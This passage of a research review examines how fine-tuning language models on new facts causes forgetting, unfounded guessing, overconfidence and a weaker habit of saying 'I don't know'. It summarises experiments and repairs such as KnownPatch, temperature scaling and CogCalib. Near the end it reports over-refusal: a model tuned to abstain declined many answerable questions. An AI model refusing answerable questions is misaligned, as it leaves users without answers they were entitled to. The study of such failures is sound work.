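The evidence for this is weak. On short questions about the same attribute, accuracy fell in seven of the 12 runs and rose in the other five. Most of the average loss came from two runs about majors, in which accuracy fell from 29.7% to 15.7% in one and 19.0% in the other. The reasoning questions drew on 80% of the known people and the short questions on only 20%, so accuracy on the short questions may have fallen more because fewer known examples protected it.

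### Restoring recall with KnownPatch

If known examples keep attention on the names, a developer might repair the damage by adding some at the end of training. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They fine-tuned the model on unknown facts about all four attributes and finished with a small set of known ones, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. They compared this with a run that shuffled the known and unknown facts together and a run of the same size that used only known facts, which served as an upper bound.

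With 5% known facts at the end, the model recovered much of the lost accuracy on the invented people and came close to the upper bound on real-world questions. With 20%, it came very close to the upper bound on the invented people and exceeded it on real-world questions. The shuffled run did worse at every percentage, so the benefit depended on the order of the examples. These gains are in old facts, though, so a developer would also need to check that the patch hadn't weakened the new ones.

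In a harder test, the team left one attribute out of the patch. The last examples might cover birth years, death years and majors, but not universities. Accuracy on the missing attribute still rose substantially, and attention to names also recovered.

This is strong evidence that the model had not lost all the facts it failed to produce. The patch contained none of the test facts, and in the harder test it contained no facts of that kind, so the model cannot have relearned them from the patch. Whatever the model recovered on the missing attribute must have survived in its parameters, though the test doesn't show that every missing fact survived.

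### Is the change in attention a cause or a symptom?

KnownPatch provides less evidence on whether low attention to names causes the errors. Attention and accuracy fell together and recovered together, which would also happen if some other change affected both. Training on the last examples updates every parameter in the model, so the recovery could have started with a change in any part of it. Geva's blocking experiments show that a model needs attention to the name to recall a fact, but they don't show that the smaller decline in attention after fine-tuning is enough to cause an error.

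Two other studies suggest that the recall failure starts in the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns in their small models trained on biographies stayed stable while recall collapsed. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen 2.5 but trained only some of its parameters. Accuracy on held-out known facts was 93.1% when they trained only the attention layers. It was 78.2% when they trained only the feed-forward layers, almost the same as when they trained all the parameters.

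These results are compatible with a failure of attention. A model calculates its attention weights from the tokens' vectors, which the feed-forward layers help produce, so training only the feed-forward layers can reduce attention to a name without changing any attention parameter. In that case, low attention would be the immediate cause of the wrong answer, but it would itself result from changes in the feed-forward layers.

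The attention-only run is also a weak test of Ghosal's theory, because half of its training facts were HighlyKnown, and the theory predicts that such facts counteract the shift away from names. A difference in format may explain why Zucchet and colleagues saw stable attention. They fine-tuned on more biographies, so their models could keep using a route they had already learned. The other two teams fine-tuned on questions, and in Ghosal's theory the shift depends on a prompt token that the model never saw in pretraining.

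Kaplan's results with invented places are harder to explain with the attention account. In Ghosal's simplified model, an unknown subject lowers attention to all other subjects in the same kind of question, whatever its name looks like. Random identifiers should then do about as much harm as realistic place names, but they did far less. In the simplified model, every subject's vector is at right angles to all the others, which isn't true of real names. If similar names have similar vectors, learning to ignore "Bergadena" could also teach a model to ignore "Bergamo", while learning to ignore "Loc_fcfb46ee" would have little effect on "Bergamo".

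## Which explanation fits which kind of error

The three explanations differ on what should make a fine-tuned model answer wrongly. If fine-tuning trains the model to guess, the damage should depend on how many unknown questions the training set pairs with definite answers, whatever those questions look like. If new facts interfere with stored ones, the damage should fall mainly on stored facts that resemble the new ones. If the model still stores the facts but fails to recall them, the damage should be reversible and should depend on how a question leads the model to a fact.

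The table compares the explanations with five results from earlier experiments.

| Observation | Learned guessing | Interference | Failed recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers do little harm | Strains: they train as many guesses as realistic names | Fits | Strains, unless similar names lose attention together |
| Harm reaches relations absent from training | Fits | Fits if different kinds of question overlap inside the model | Strains: the new questions use other words |
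| Wrong answers copy the labels of unfamiliar examples | Fits | Fits in part | Fits in part |
| Errors follow shared wording | Silent | Fits if wording is part of what overlaps | Fits |
| A little known data late in training repairs much | Fits in part: it may teach the model to use its knowledge again | Strains if interference erases facts | Fits |

The evidence on wording is stronger than the comparison of short questions with reasoning tasks suggested. Dang and colleagues also wrote four variants of each reasoning task, combining similar or different wording with the same or a different meaning. Accuracy on the original task fell by 25.6% after training on unknown people in that task. On variants with similar wording, accuracy fell by 18.8% when the meaning was the same and by 16.6% when the meaning was different. On variants with different wording, it fell by only 6.7% and 5.9%, respectively.

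Wording can't explain everything, though. In the synthetic-name tests, the question was worded identically for realistic names and identifiers, but only the realistic names did serious harm. Both results make sense if the harm depends on how similar whole questions are, including the name and the words around it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* similarly defines a key as a person's name together with the attribute in question. Questions about other relations would then overlap less with the training questions, which could explain why performance on them fell less.

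Label copying is weaker evidence than it looks, because interference can also cause it. In the same paper's memory model, new facts can push every stored fact towards the answers that are common among the new ones. But a uniform push can't explain why Kang and colleagues' model learned to abstain selectively only when the "I don't know" targets were attached to unfamiliar questions. The same number of targets placed at random should have pushed the model equally hard.

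The attention account also conflicts with one experiment. Dang and colleagues repeated their training with a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their earlier values. With the penalty, accuracy fell much less on the attribute with unknown facts and on real-world questions, but attention to names on the real-world questions fell further than without it. Changes in the attention layers therefore seem to contribute to the errors, but the amount of attention to a name is a poor guide to whether the model will recall the fact.

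### What accuracy on known facts can test

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from the identifier result that learned guessing was not the main cause of the errors they measured. They tested only accuracy on held-out known facts, so their conclusion applies to forgetting errors, and learned guessing may still be the main cause of unfounded answers.

Suppose two fine-tuned models each answer 930 of 1,000 held-out known questions correctly. On another 1,000 questions that neither can answer, the first abstains 600 times and gives 400 unfounded answers, while the second names a country every time. Training on identifiers could have turned a model like the first into one like the second without changing its accuracy on the held-out known questions.

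To detect a loss of abstention, researchers need to start with a model that abstains. Base models seldom abstain without being taught to, and every target in these experiments was a definite answer, even in the runs that used only known facts. Adding unknown questions to the test would not have been enough, because all the models might have answered nearly everything.

Kaplan's attention-only run is further evidence against learned guessing as the cause of forgetting errors. The model saw the same Unknown questions with the same definite answers, but it learned just 1% of them and forgot very little. If practice at answering unknown questions were enough to cause forgetting errors, this model should have made many more of them. These errors seem to occur only when the model learns the new facts.

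The "I don't know" experiment by Gekhman and colleagues can't distinguish interference from learned guessing. Changing the targets removed both the new facts and the practice at guessing, so it should help under either explanation.

### A reply on behalf of learned guessing

Because the identifiers are easy to recognise, a defender of the guessing view can argue that the model learned to guess only for inputs that look like the training names. Training on identifiers would then not lead the model to guess about Milan, but training on names like Bergadena would lead it to guess about anything that looks like a place.

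The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a habit of guessing would override a fact the model had recalled under every prompt. It also makes the guessing view similar to the interference view, since in both, a response learned for one name spreads to similar names.

The wrong answers could still show whether the model has learned a general guess or is suffering from interference. Suppose the training set assigns invented places evenly to 100 countries, but three of the five invented names that the model represents most similarly to Milan are assigned to Greece. If the model has learned a general guess, it should answer "Greece" for Milan about as often as any other wrong country. If interference is the cause, it should answer "Greece" much more often, because stored facts shift towards the answers of the new facts that overlap with them most. Kaplan and colleagues assigned countries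 at random, so their design would suit this test well.

### Whether the lost facts survive

Interference and failed recall can both explain the same error. Interference is a cause of damage, while failed recall describes a fact that the model still stores but can't produce. Kaplan and colleagues accept that new facts could disrupt the recall of an old fact without erasing it. Whether the old facts survive is therefore a separate question, which relearning tests address most directly.

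In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and then on questions about them. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%, and later rose to about 20%.

To find out what had survived, they took copies of the model at different stages, retrained each for one epoch on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. The halves did not overlap, so the retraining could not teach the model the test answers. Retraining brought accuracy back to nearly 100% after the first 150 steps on new people and to 96% at the end of training on them. It recovered all but about 4 of the roughly 80 points of accuracy the model had lost.

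Zheng and colleagues describe the temporary loss as a loss of task alignment, meaning that the model could no longer apply its knowledge to the task. Their measurements of the weights support this. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training, which suggests that those steps were undoing it. Later steps changed the weights in quite different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

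This result doesn't apply directly to the PaLM 2 and Qwen experiments, because Zheng's model collapsed before it had learned the new facts, while PaLM 2 and Qwen declined as they learned them. Their decline may be more like the slow drop in recovered accuracy from 100% to 96%, which relearning did not reverse.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* recovered old facts without further training. The team fine-tuned the open model OLMo 2 1B on documents containing new facts. They split the resulting change in each weight matrix into components and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. The edit also removed some new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy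 on new facts.

The edit worked even when the new facts were about real entities, where continued training had not helped. Those facts stated which companies made certain products. The paper's explanation is that the kind of product suggests the kind of maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker. A general shift towards the new answers stays useful for such facts, so training never reverses it. Invented people give no clue to their employers or cities, and for facts about them the shift faded as the model learned each fact individually.

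An important limit of the OLMo experiment is that its new answers did not overlap with the answers to the old facts. In the paper's memory model, when old and new facts drew on the same answers, recall of the old ones declined slowly and removing the shared shift barely helped. Kaplan's old and new places shared a list of countries, and the vectors for the old places moved relative to one another instead of moving together. Both features suggest the lasting kind of damage. But late training on known facts restored much of the lost recall in Dang's models, even though the people in that dataset shared a list of 50 universities. A relearning test on models trained like Kaplan's would help resolve this conflict.

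Researchers can also look for a lost answer inside the model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, making eight right-wrong pairs. Token probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and asking the model whether each answer was true ranked it higher in five. A classifier trained on the model's internal activations ranked all eight pairs correctly.

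Across 1,700 questions and three models, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than the best method based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing, though how weak depends on the model. The study did not compare models before and after fine-tuning on new facts, but its method could be used to do so. If the classifier still ranked Punta Gorda above Belmopan after the model had switched its answer to Belmopan, the fact would still be stored in the model. A lower ranking would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also changes the activations that the classifier reads.

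Calderon and colleagues offer a simpler test: let the model reason before it answers. In models built for reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, so most of the benefit probably came from better access to stored facts. Their study didn't involve fine-tuning on new facts either, but the same comparison would work on a fine-tuned model.

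Their results also suggest that "Unknown" means different things in small and large models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model neither encoded nor answered correctly fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages in the sample, but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had encoded. If a 1.5-billion-parameter model never produces an obscure fact, the fact may well be missing from the model. In a leading model, the same fact may be stored but hard to recall. Training on it might then strengthen an existing link instead of creating a new one. Most of the controlled evidence on fine-tuning comes from models much smaller than Gemini 3 Pro.

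### An experiment that would decide

A single experiment could measure both kinds of error in the same models. Researchers would start with a model trained to answer the questions it can answer correctly and say "I don't know" to the rest. They would then fine-tune one copy on 10,000 invented places with realistic names and another on 10,000 places with random identifiers, using only definite answers. The identifiers should not share a prefix, such as "Loc_", that the model could use as a cue. A third copy, fine-tuned on the same number of facts it already answered correctly, would show how much abstention the model loses just from training on definite answers.

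After each epoch, the researchers would record three things:

- accuracy on held-out known facts;
- the share of unknown questions that get a definite answer, with separate scores for obscure real places and for new identifiers;
- how many steps of training on other known facts it takes to bring back the facts the model has lost.

| Explanation | Accuracy on known facts | Definite answers to unknown questions | Return of lost facts |
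|---|---|---|---|
| A general habit of guessing | Falls equally after both kinds of name | Increase for every kind of name | Fast |
| Guessing tied to how a name looks | Falls only after realistic names | Increase only for names like those in training | Fast |
| Interference that erases facts | Falls mainly after realistic names | No clear prediction | Little or none |
| Interference that blocks recall | Falls mainly after realistic names | No clear prediction | Fast |

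The relearning score needs a large test set. After training on 10,000 new facts, Kaplan's model lost 10.3 points when the facts used realistic names and 2.1 when they used identifiers. With 1,000 held-out facts, that is about 103 lost facts for realistic names and 21 for identifiers. If half of them came back, the standard error of the score would be about 5 points for realistic names and 11 for identifiers, so the identifier run would need several times as many held-out facts to be equally precise.

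The most informative outcome would be a model that still recalls the facts it already knew after training on identifiers, but no longer abstains on obscure real places. If the copy trained on known facts still abstained, training on new facts would have caused the guessing without causing forgetting. A developer would then need separate remedies for the guessing and for the forgetting that realistic names cause.

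## How fine-tuning changes calibration

Fine-tuning can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. For example, a model asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize might give "Punta Gorda" a probability of 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.99 afterwards. The answer is correct both times, but 0.99 may be too high given how often the model is right on similar questions. Most of the evidence comes from studies of instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a base model on a wide range of requests and good responses. Many developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce responses that people prefer.

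### From base model to chat assistant

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a subset of MMLU and grouped the answer options by the probability the model assigned to them. The share of correct options in each group roughly matched the assigned probability before post-training, but the match was much worse afterward. Later papers often cite this result, but it covers only one model and one test. GPT-4's post-training also included both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which of them worsened calibration.

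Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, examined the two steps separately in LLaMA-7B, an open base model. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on equal-sized samples from two instruction sets: Alpaca, which a GPT model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. They then measured ECE on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages, and MMLU.

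Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and in almost every run more epochs made it worse still. Training on Alpaca hurt calibration the most. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, but its ECE rose quickly after that. Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model hurt calibration little further. Accuracy was generally stable, so forgotten facts can't account for much of the increase in ECE.

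With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 over successive epochs, while full fine-tuning raised it noticeably. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its responses are so alike, though they admit that this is mostly intuition. Repetition probably contributes too, because a model can memorise a small dataset that it sees several times. Zhu and colleagues found that longer pretraining, which uses a huge and varied body of text, improved calibration.

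Newer models show a similar decline. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models: Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Gemma 3 (4B and 27B). They tested each tuned version twice, once with the plain prompt they used for the base model and once in its normal chat format. The table shows ECE on MMLU, averaged over the six models.

| How the team measured confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
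|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Under every measure, tuning raised ECE more than the chat format did. The effect varied a lot between models. With token probabilities, ECE went from 0.06 to 0.11 in Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 in Gemma 3 4B.

The figures for stated confidence are so high partly because the team asked separately about all four options of each question, including those the model would not have chosen. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but when the team presented each option as the model's own answer, the totals averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. That is 50–79% per option, although only 25% of the options were correct. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and the share of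 options that were correct.

### The same answer from the user and from the model

The chat format still did some harm, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that it makes a model treat an answer as its own. To test this, they showed the tuned models a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They placed the answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message.

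The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn of the conversation. The average difference was 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 on the verbal scale. Confidence was higher for right and wrong answers alike, which made calibration worse. GPT-5.2, a proprietary model from OpenAI, showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result. The team interprets this to mean that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Some of the gap may come from a slight difference in wording, since one prompt used "your answer" and the other "the answer". But the gap was in the same direction on maths problems, questions about common misconceptions and a version of MMLU without answer options.

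*BaseCal* (2026) lists four competing explanations from earlier research for overconfidence after post-training: reward models that favour confident responses, preference training that concentrates probability on a single answer, catastrophic forgetting, and overlap between the fine-tuning data and what the model learned in pretraining. The last explanation implies that training on familiar facts, rather than new ones, causes the overconfidence.

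### The case against familiar facts

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested the effect on calibration by varying how much of the training data the model already knew. They used SliCK to sort questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, into known and unknown. They built six training sets of equal size, with ratios of unknown to known questions running from 5:0 to 0:5, and fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B on each.

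The model's calibration got worse as the set included more known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two tests the model had not trained on, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematical word problems). Even the set with one known question in five led to a higher ECE than the set with none. Accuracy followed no regular trend across the six sets, so it can't explain the pattern. The same effect appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and in full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

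The training curves suggest why fine-tuning changes calibration. When the model trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together.

The training loss explains why confidence can keep rising. Suppose the model already gives the correct option a probability of 0.80. Raising this to 0.99 doesn't change the answer, but it reduces the loss on that question from 0.22 to 0.01. Training therefore continues to reward extra confidence even when accuracy can't improve further. A developer who tracks only accuracy won't notice, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers generally don't measure calibration.

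Training on known questions also made the model's confidence less informative. Its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. At step 600, the AUROC for using confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions.

The make-up of the training sets may explain some of this. When the training questions are known, the model's first choice is usually right, so training pushes the model toward near-certainty in its first choices. But the test includes questions that the model gets wrong, and if it is 99% confident on every question and answers 85% correctly, its ECE is 0.14. When the training questions are unknown, the model's first choice is usually wrong at the start, so training first has to lower its confidence in that choice.

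If this is right, removing known questions from an ordinary training set would not reliably help, because the set already has a mix of easy and hard questions similar to the test's. Wang and colleagues did find that removing them gave inconsistent results. Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. They suggest that the best proportion depends on the dataset.

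### Whether this contradicts the advice to filter

Gekhman and colleagues found that removing Unknown facts protects a model's accuracy during long training. But this leaves a training set made up entirely of known facts, and sets of that kind gave the worst calibration in Wang's experiments.

The two findings can both be true because they are about different outcomes. A fine-tuned model that is 90% accurate and always 99% confident would have an ECE of 0.09. One that is 80% accurate and always 82% confident would have an ECE of only 0.02, but would give twice as many wrong answers. Fine-tuning on new facts could similarly improve calibration while causing forgetting errors.

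The PaLM 2 results hint at the pattern that Wang describes. Long training on HighlyKnown facts alone hardly changed the model's accuracy. When accuracy stays flat, rising confidence turns into overconfidence, but Gekhman and colleagues did not report the model's calibration.

"Unknown" also means something different in a multiple-choice test. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the right one about a quarter of the time, so the answer should soon count as known under SliCK. If the model never picks the right option in many attempts, it must be biased toward a wrong one. Training on such a question corrects that bias, which may help with related science questions, whereas learning that Benedict is in Hubbard County doesn't help with any other place.

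The difference in the kind of question probably explains much of the disagreement over accuracy. In Wang's deletion test, accuracy rose as the team removed known questions. Yet Ye and colleagues found that closed-book accuracy was lowest after training on facts the model had never completed correctly. Both teams used Llama 3 8B, so the model is a less likely cause.

It doesn't explain the calibration result, though. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing the answer options so that the model had to write out each answer. Calibration again got worse as the share of known questions grew.

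The loss of accuracy in PaLM 2 and the overconfidence in Wang's runs both grew late in training, so stopping early should limit both. In a short run, a developer may be able to leave unknown facts in the data with little loss of accuracy and some improvement in calibration. This is less certain for the Llama models in Ye's study, which lost accuracy within a single epoch.

Developers who have to train for a long time on closed-book facts do face this conflict. Wang and colleagues did not track held-out known facts, so their experiments don't show how much accuracy a model would lose for a given gain in calibration. Filtering still looks like the better choice here, because several of the repairs below can correct inflated confidence after training, but none of them restores a fact that the model has stopped producing.

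### A study of 216 combinations

Both of these studies use short answers that are either right or wrong. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covered a wider range of tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a supplied passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The team fine-tuned six models, from the older, smaller BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen 2.5 14B, and calculated 12 confidence scores for each, giving 216 combinations of task, model and score. Some scores used token probabilities, some used agreement among samples and some combined the two.

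A translation can be partly right, so the team did not use ECE. They used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well a confidence score ranks outputs by quality. One discards the outputs in order, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. If A is the area under the resulting curve, then

PRR = (A_confidence − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

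where the perfect ranking discards the worst outputs first. A PRR of 1 is ideal, 0 is no better than discarding at random, and a negative value is worse than random. Like AUROC, it shows whether confidence separates good outputs from bad ones, but not whether 80% confidence means 80% correct.

After fine-tuning, PRR was lower in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and higher in 104 (47 significant). The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes calibration substantially and in a direction that can't be predicted from the original model.

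The even split results partly from how the team counted. Some of the 12 scores, such as token probability, rise when a model is more confident, while others, such as entropy (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability), fall. The team did not reverse the second kind before calculating PRR. With BART on SQuAD, for example, PRR rose by 0.63 for average token probability and fell by 0.64 for average token entropy. These changes almost certainly reflect the same improvement, but the team counted one as better calibration and the other as worse.

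The pattern is clearer for average token probability alone, whose PRR rose in 13 of the 18 model-task pairs. Four of the five declines were in mathematics. But this comparison makes fine-tuning look better than it is, because some of the models could barely attempt the tasks beforehand. Between the first epoch and the end of training, PRR fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, though only two of those declines were statistically significant.

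The study is weak evidence that fine-tuning is equally likely to help or harm, but it better supports the claim that a confidence score needs retesting after any further training. Average PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next in some combinations. In a separate test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the AUROC of token probability rose from 0.56 to 0.64 in BART but fell from 0.69 to 0.55 in Qwen 2.5 14B.

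### Why confidence follows the training data

In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B became more confident in 53% of its SQuAD answers from one epoch to the next, but the answers improved in only 8% of cases. With BART and Flan-T5, many pairs of SQuAD and GSM8K outputs went from correctly ranked to wrongly ranked because the model's confidence in one output changed while that output's quality did not.

Fine-tuning can cause miscalibration, likely because token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, and fine-tuning changes what the model expects. Each step raises the probability of the target answers. Because the model represents similar questions in overlapping ways, it also raises the probability of similar answers, whether or not they are true. After training on thousands of capitals, a model may give any short place name a high probability when a question asks for a capital. For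 Belize, that could include Punta Gorda as well as the correct answer, Belmopan.

To test this, the team used the models' internal vectors to measure how similar each test example was to its nearest neighbour in the training set, then checked whether the models were more confident on more similar examples. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. For BART, the values were 0.10 to 0.21 on SQuAD and 0.12 to 0.32 on GSM8K, and most were statistically significant. For Flan-T5, they were small but positive on SQuAD and close to zero or slightly negative on GSM8K. Neither model showed a reliable positive relation in translation.

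The evidence for this explanation is limited, since it comes from two small models and the relation is weak even where it exists. But the explanation fits Wang's result. The model already assigns its highest probabilities to the answers to known facts, so with these facts further training can most easily add confidence without adding accuracy.

Calibration after fine-tuning also depends on pretraining. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found that the correlation between confidence and performance was about 0.8 on science tasks but negative on commonsense tasks, where models were overconfident in wrong answers. It also found that instruction tuning does not easily overwrite such patterns. A model could therefore begin fine-tuning with good calibration in one subject and poor calibration in another.

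### Rescaling the probabilities

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in general. A model computes a score z for each possible answer or token and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by a single number T first:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σⱼ exp(z_j / T)

Dividing the model's scores by a temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. If two options have scores that differ by 3, the model gives the preferred one a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The options stay in the same order, so the model's first choice does not change. The developer picks the T that gives the best calibration on a separate set of questions with known answers.

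Temperature scaling adjusts token probabilities. It affects agreement among samples only if the developer also draws the samples at the new temperature, and it affects the confidence a model states in words only if it happens to change those words. It also depends on the labelled questions resembling the ones users will ask. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own method, CogCalib, in Llama 3 8B. The table averages the ECE values they reported. The first column covers five multiple-choice tasks, each used for both training and testing. For the other two columns, they trained the model on questions with written answers and tested it on six multiple-choice tests on other subjects.

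| Method | Same task | Trained on HotpotQA, other tests | Trained on MedMCQA, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.145 | 0.198 | 0.144 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.114 | 0.300 | 0.432 |
| CogCalib, label smoothing | 0.045 | 0.088 | 0.078 |
| CogCalib, margin penalty | 0.046 | 0.127 | 0.073 |
| CogCalib, entropy penalty | 0.061 | 0.103 | 0.092 |

Temperature scaling slightly improved calibration when the task stayed the same but seriously harmed it when the task changed. On ARC-Challenge, after training on MedMCQA, scaling raised ECE from 0.07 to 0.59. The model answered 74% of those questions correctly, so overconfidence could have added at most 0.26 to the ECE, and most of the error must have been underconfidence. The temperature chosen for written medical answers was evidently far too high for multiple-choice science questions.

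### CogCalib's selective penalty

CogCalib works during training. It follows from the finding that known examples inflate confidence, and it restrains confidence only on those:

L = L_CE + I × α × L_cal

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, L_cal is a penalty on overconfidence, and α sets the strength of that penalty. The switch I is 1 if the example is already part of the model's knowledge and 0 if it isn't.

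Running SliCK throughout training would be too slow, so CogCalib uses the loss instead and counts an example as known if its loss is below a threshold t. The model first trains briefly on the task to learn the expected answer format, because an unfamiliar format can raise the loss even on a known fact. At regular intervals, CogCalib then checks a sample of training questions and resets t to the value that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The threshold classified about 99% of multiple-choice questions and 84% of questions with written answers correctly.

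Whether the penalty applies to an example depends on the model's current loss on that example, not on what the model knew before training. Once the model has learned a new fact, its loss on that example falls below t and the penalty applies there too.

Wang and colleagues tried three penalties. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct option from 100%. With four options and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the target would be 92.5% for the correct option and 2.5% for each of the others, so raising the correct option's probability above 92.5% would no longer reduce the loss. The margin penalty applies only when the top score exceeds another by more than a set amount. The entropy penalty discourages the model from putting nearly all its probability on one answer.

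Across seven tasks, CogCalib reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 65% on the multiple-choice tasks alone. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly in most tests. The selection of examples seems to matter, because accuracy fell when the penalty was applied to every example or to a random subset as large as the one CogCalib selects. The method also worked on three other models, though none had more than 13 billion parameters.

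These results cover only output probabilities, with the geometric mean as the score for longer answers. CogCalib changes the model's parameters, so it might also affect agreement among samples or stated confidence, but Wang and colleagues did not measure either.

### Repairing a model after alignment

CogCalib does not help a developer whose model has already become overconfident through preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this overconfidence to preference collapse, in which training on human preferences makes a model favour one response too strongly over the alternatives. This tendency carries over to questions with a single correct answer.

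The paper's remedy is more fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant subject. A model that preference training has made far too confident can improve when it trains on questions that reveal its errors. This need not contradict the evidence that fine-tuning causes overconfidence, because the starting point is different.

The paper divides models into two regimes according to bounds on their expected calibration error (ECE). In the calibratable regime, calibration-aware fine-tuning can correct confidence without reducing performance. Further training for higher performance moves the model into the non-calibratable regime, where good calibration and the best performance are no longer compatible. For models in this regime, the paper adds an ECE penalty to the training loss, which keeps the error low but does not remove it. The penalty acts on the model's output probabilities, so any effect on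 the confidence expressed in the model's answers would be indirect.

*BaseCal* does not need labelled answers, unlike temperature scaling and this kind of fine-tuning. It corrects the post-trained model's confidence using signals from the original base model, which is usually better calibrated. This assumes that the base model is well calibrated on the subject in question, which the results on commonsense tasks suggest is not always true.

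### Asking for confidence in a different way

Users of a commercial model often can't retrain it or see its token probabilities, so they have to rely on the confidence it states in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after temperature scaling. In the six open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probabilities. The results may differ partly because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option, including the obviously wrong ones, and partly because the studies used different models. Neither result may hold for a model after further fine-tuning.

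Because models are biased towards their own answers, a user may get better-calibrated confidence by putting the model's answer in a new message, as if it were the user's own suggestion, and asking how likely it is to be correct. On MMLU this reduced ECE by an average of 0.10 with P(True), 0.18 with a stated percentage and 0.26 on the verbal scale. The reductions were smaller on GSM8K (0.08 to 0.14) and TruthfulQA (0.06 to 0.08).

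The method needs no labels or training, but it corrects only the confidence a model reports when asked. It does not change the answer or its token probabilities, so it would not help a system that uses those probabilities to decide whether to answer or abstain.

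## How fine-tuning weakens the habit of saying "I don't know"

Developers train many chat models to say "I don't know" in response to some questions. Fine-tuning can weaken this habit even in a model that still recalls every fact it knew before. This loss is harder to measure than forgetting, because the right response to some questions is to give no answer.

### Testing whether a model declines the right questions

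Researchers usually mix questions that have no valid answer with similar ones that do. For example, "Why did Toledo District choose Belmopan as its capital?" has a false premise, but replacing "Toledo District" with "Belize" makes it answerable. FalseQA contains questions with false premises of this kind. NEC (Non-existent Concepts) contains questions about invented things, and RefuNQ contains ordinary search questions altered so that a model should decline them. SelfAware includes questions nobody can answer, such as "where are all aliens located?"

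The refusal rate on unanswerable questions is misleading by itself, because over-refusal raises it too. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter model that developers had fine-tuned to abstain when retrieved documents lacked the answer. Its rate of correct abstention was 89.3%, compared with 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. (Part of the problem was a mismatch in rules, since the test also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge.)

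Two common measures use both kinds of question. The refusal gap is the refusal rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. The F1 score combines recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, with precision, the share of its refusals that are on unanswerable questions:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

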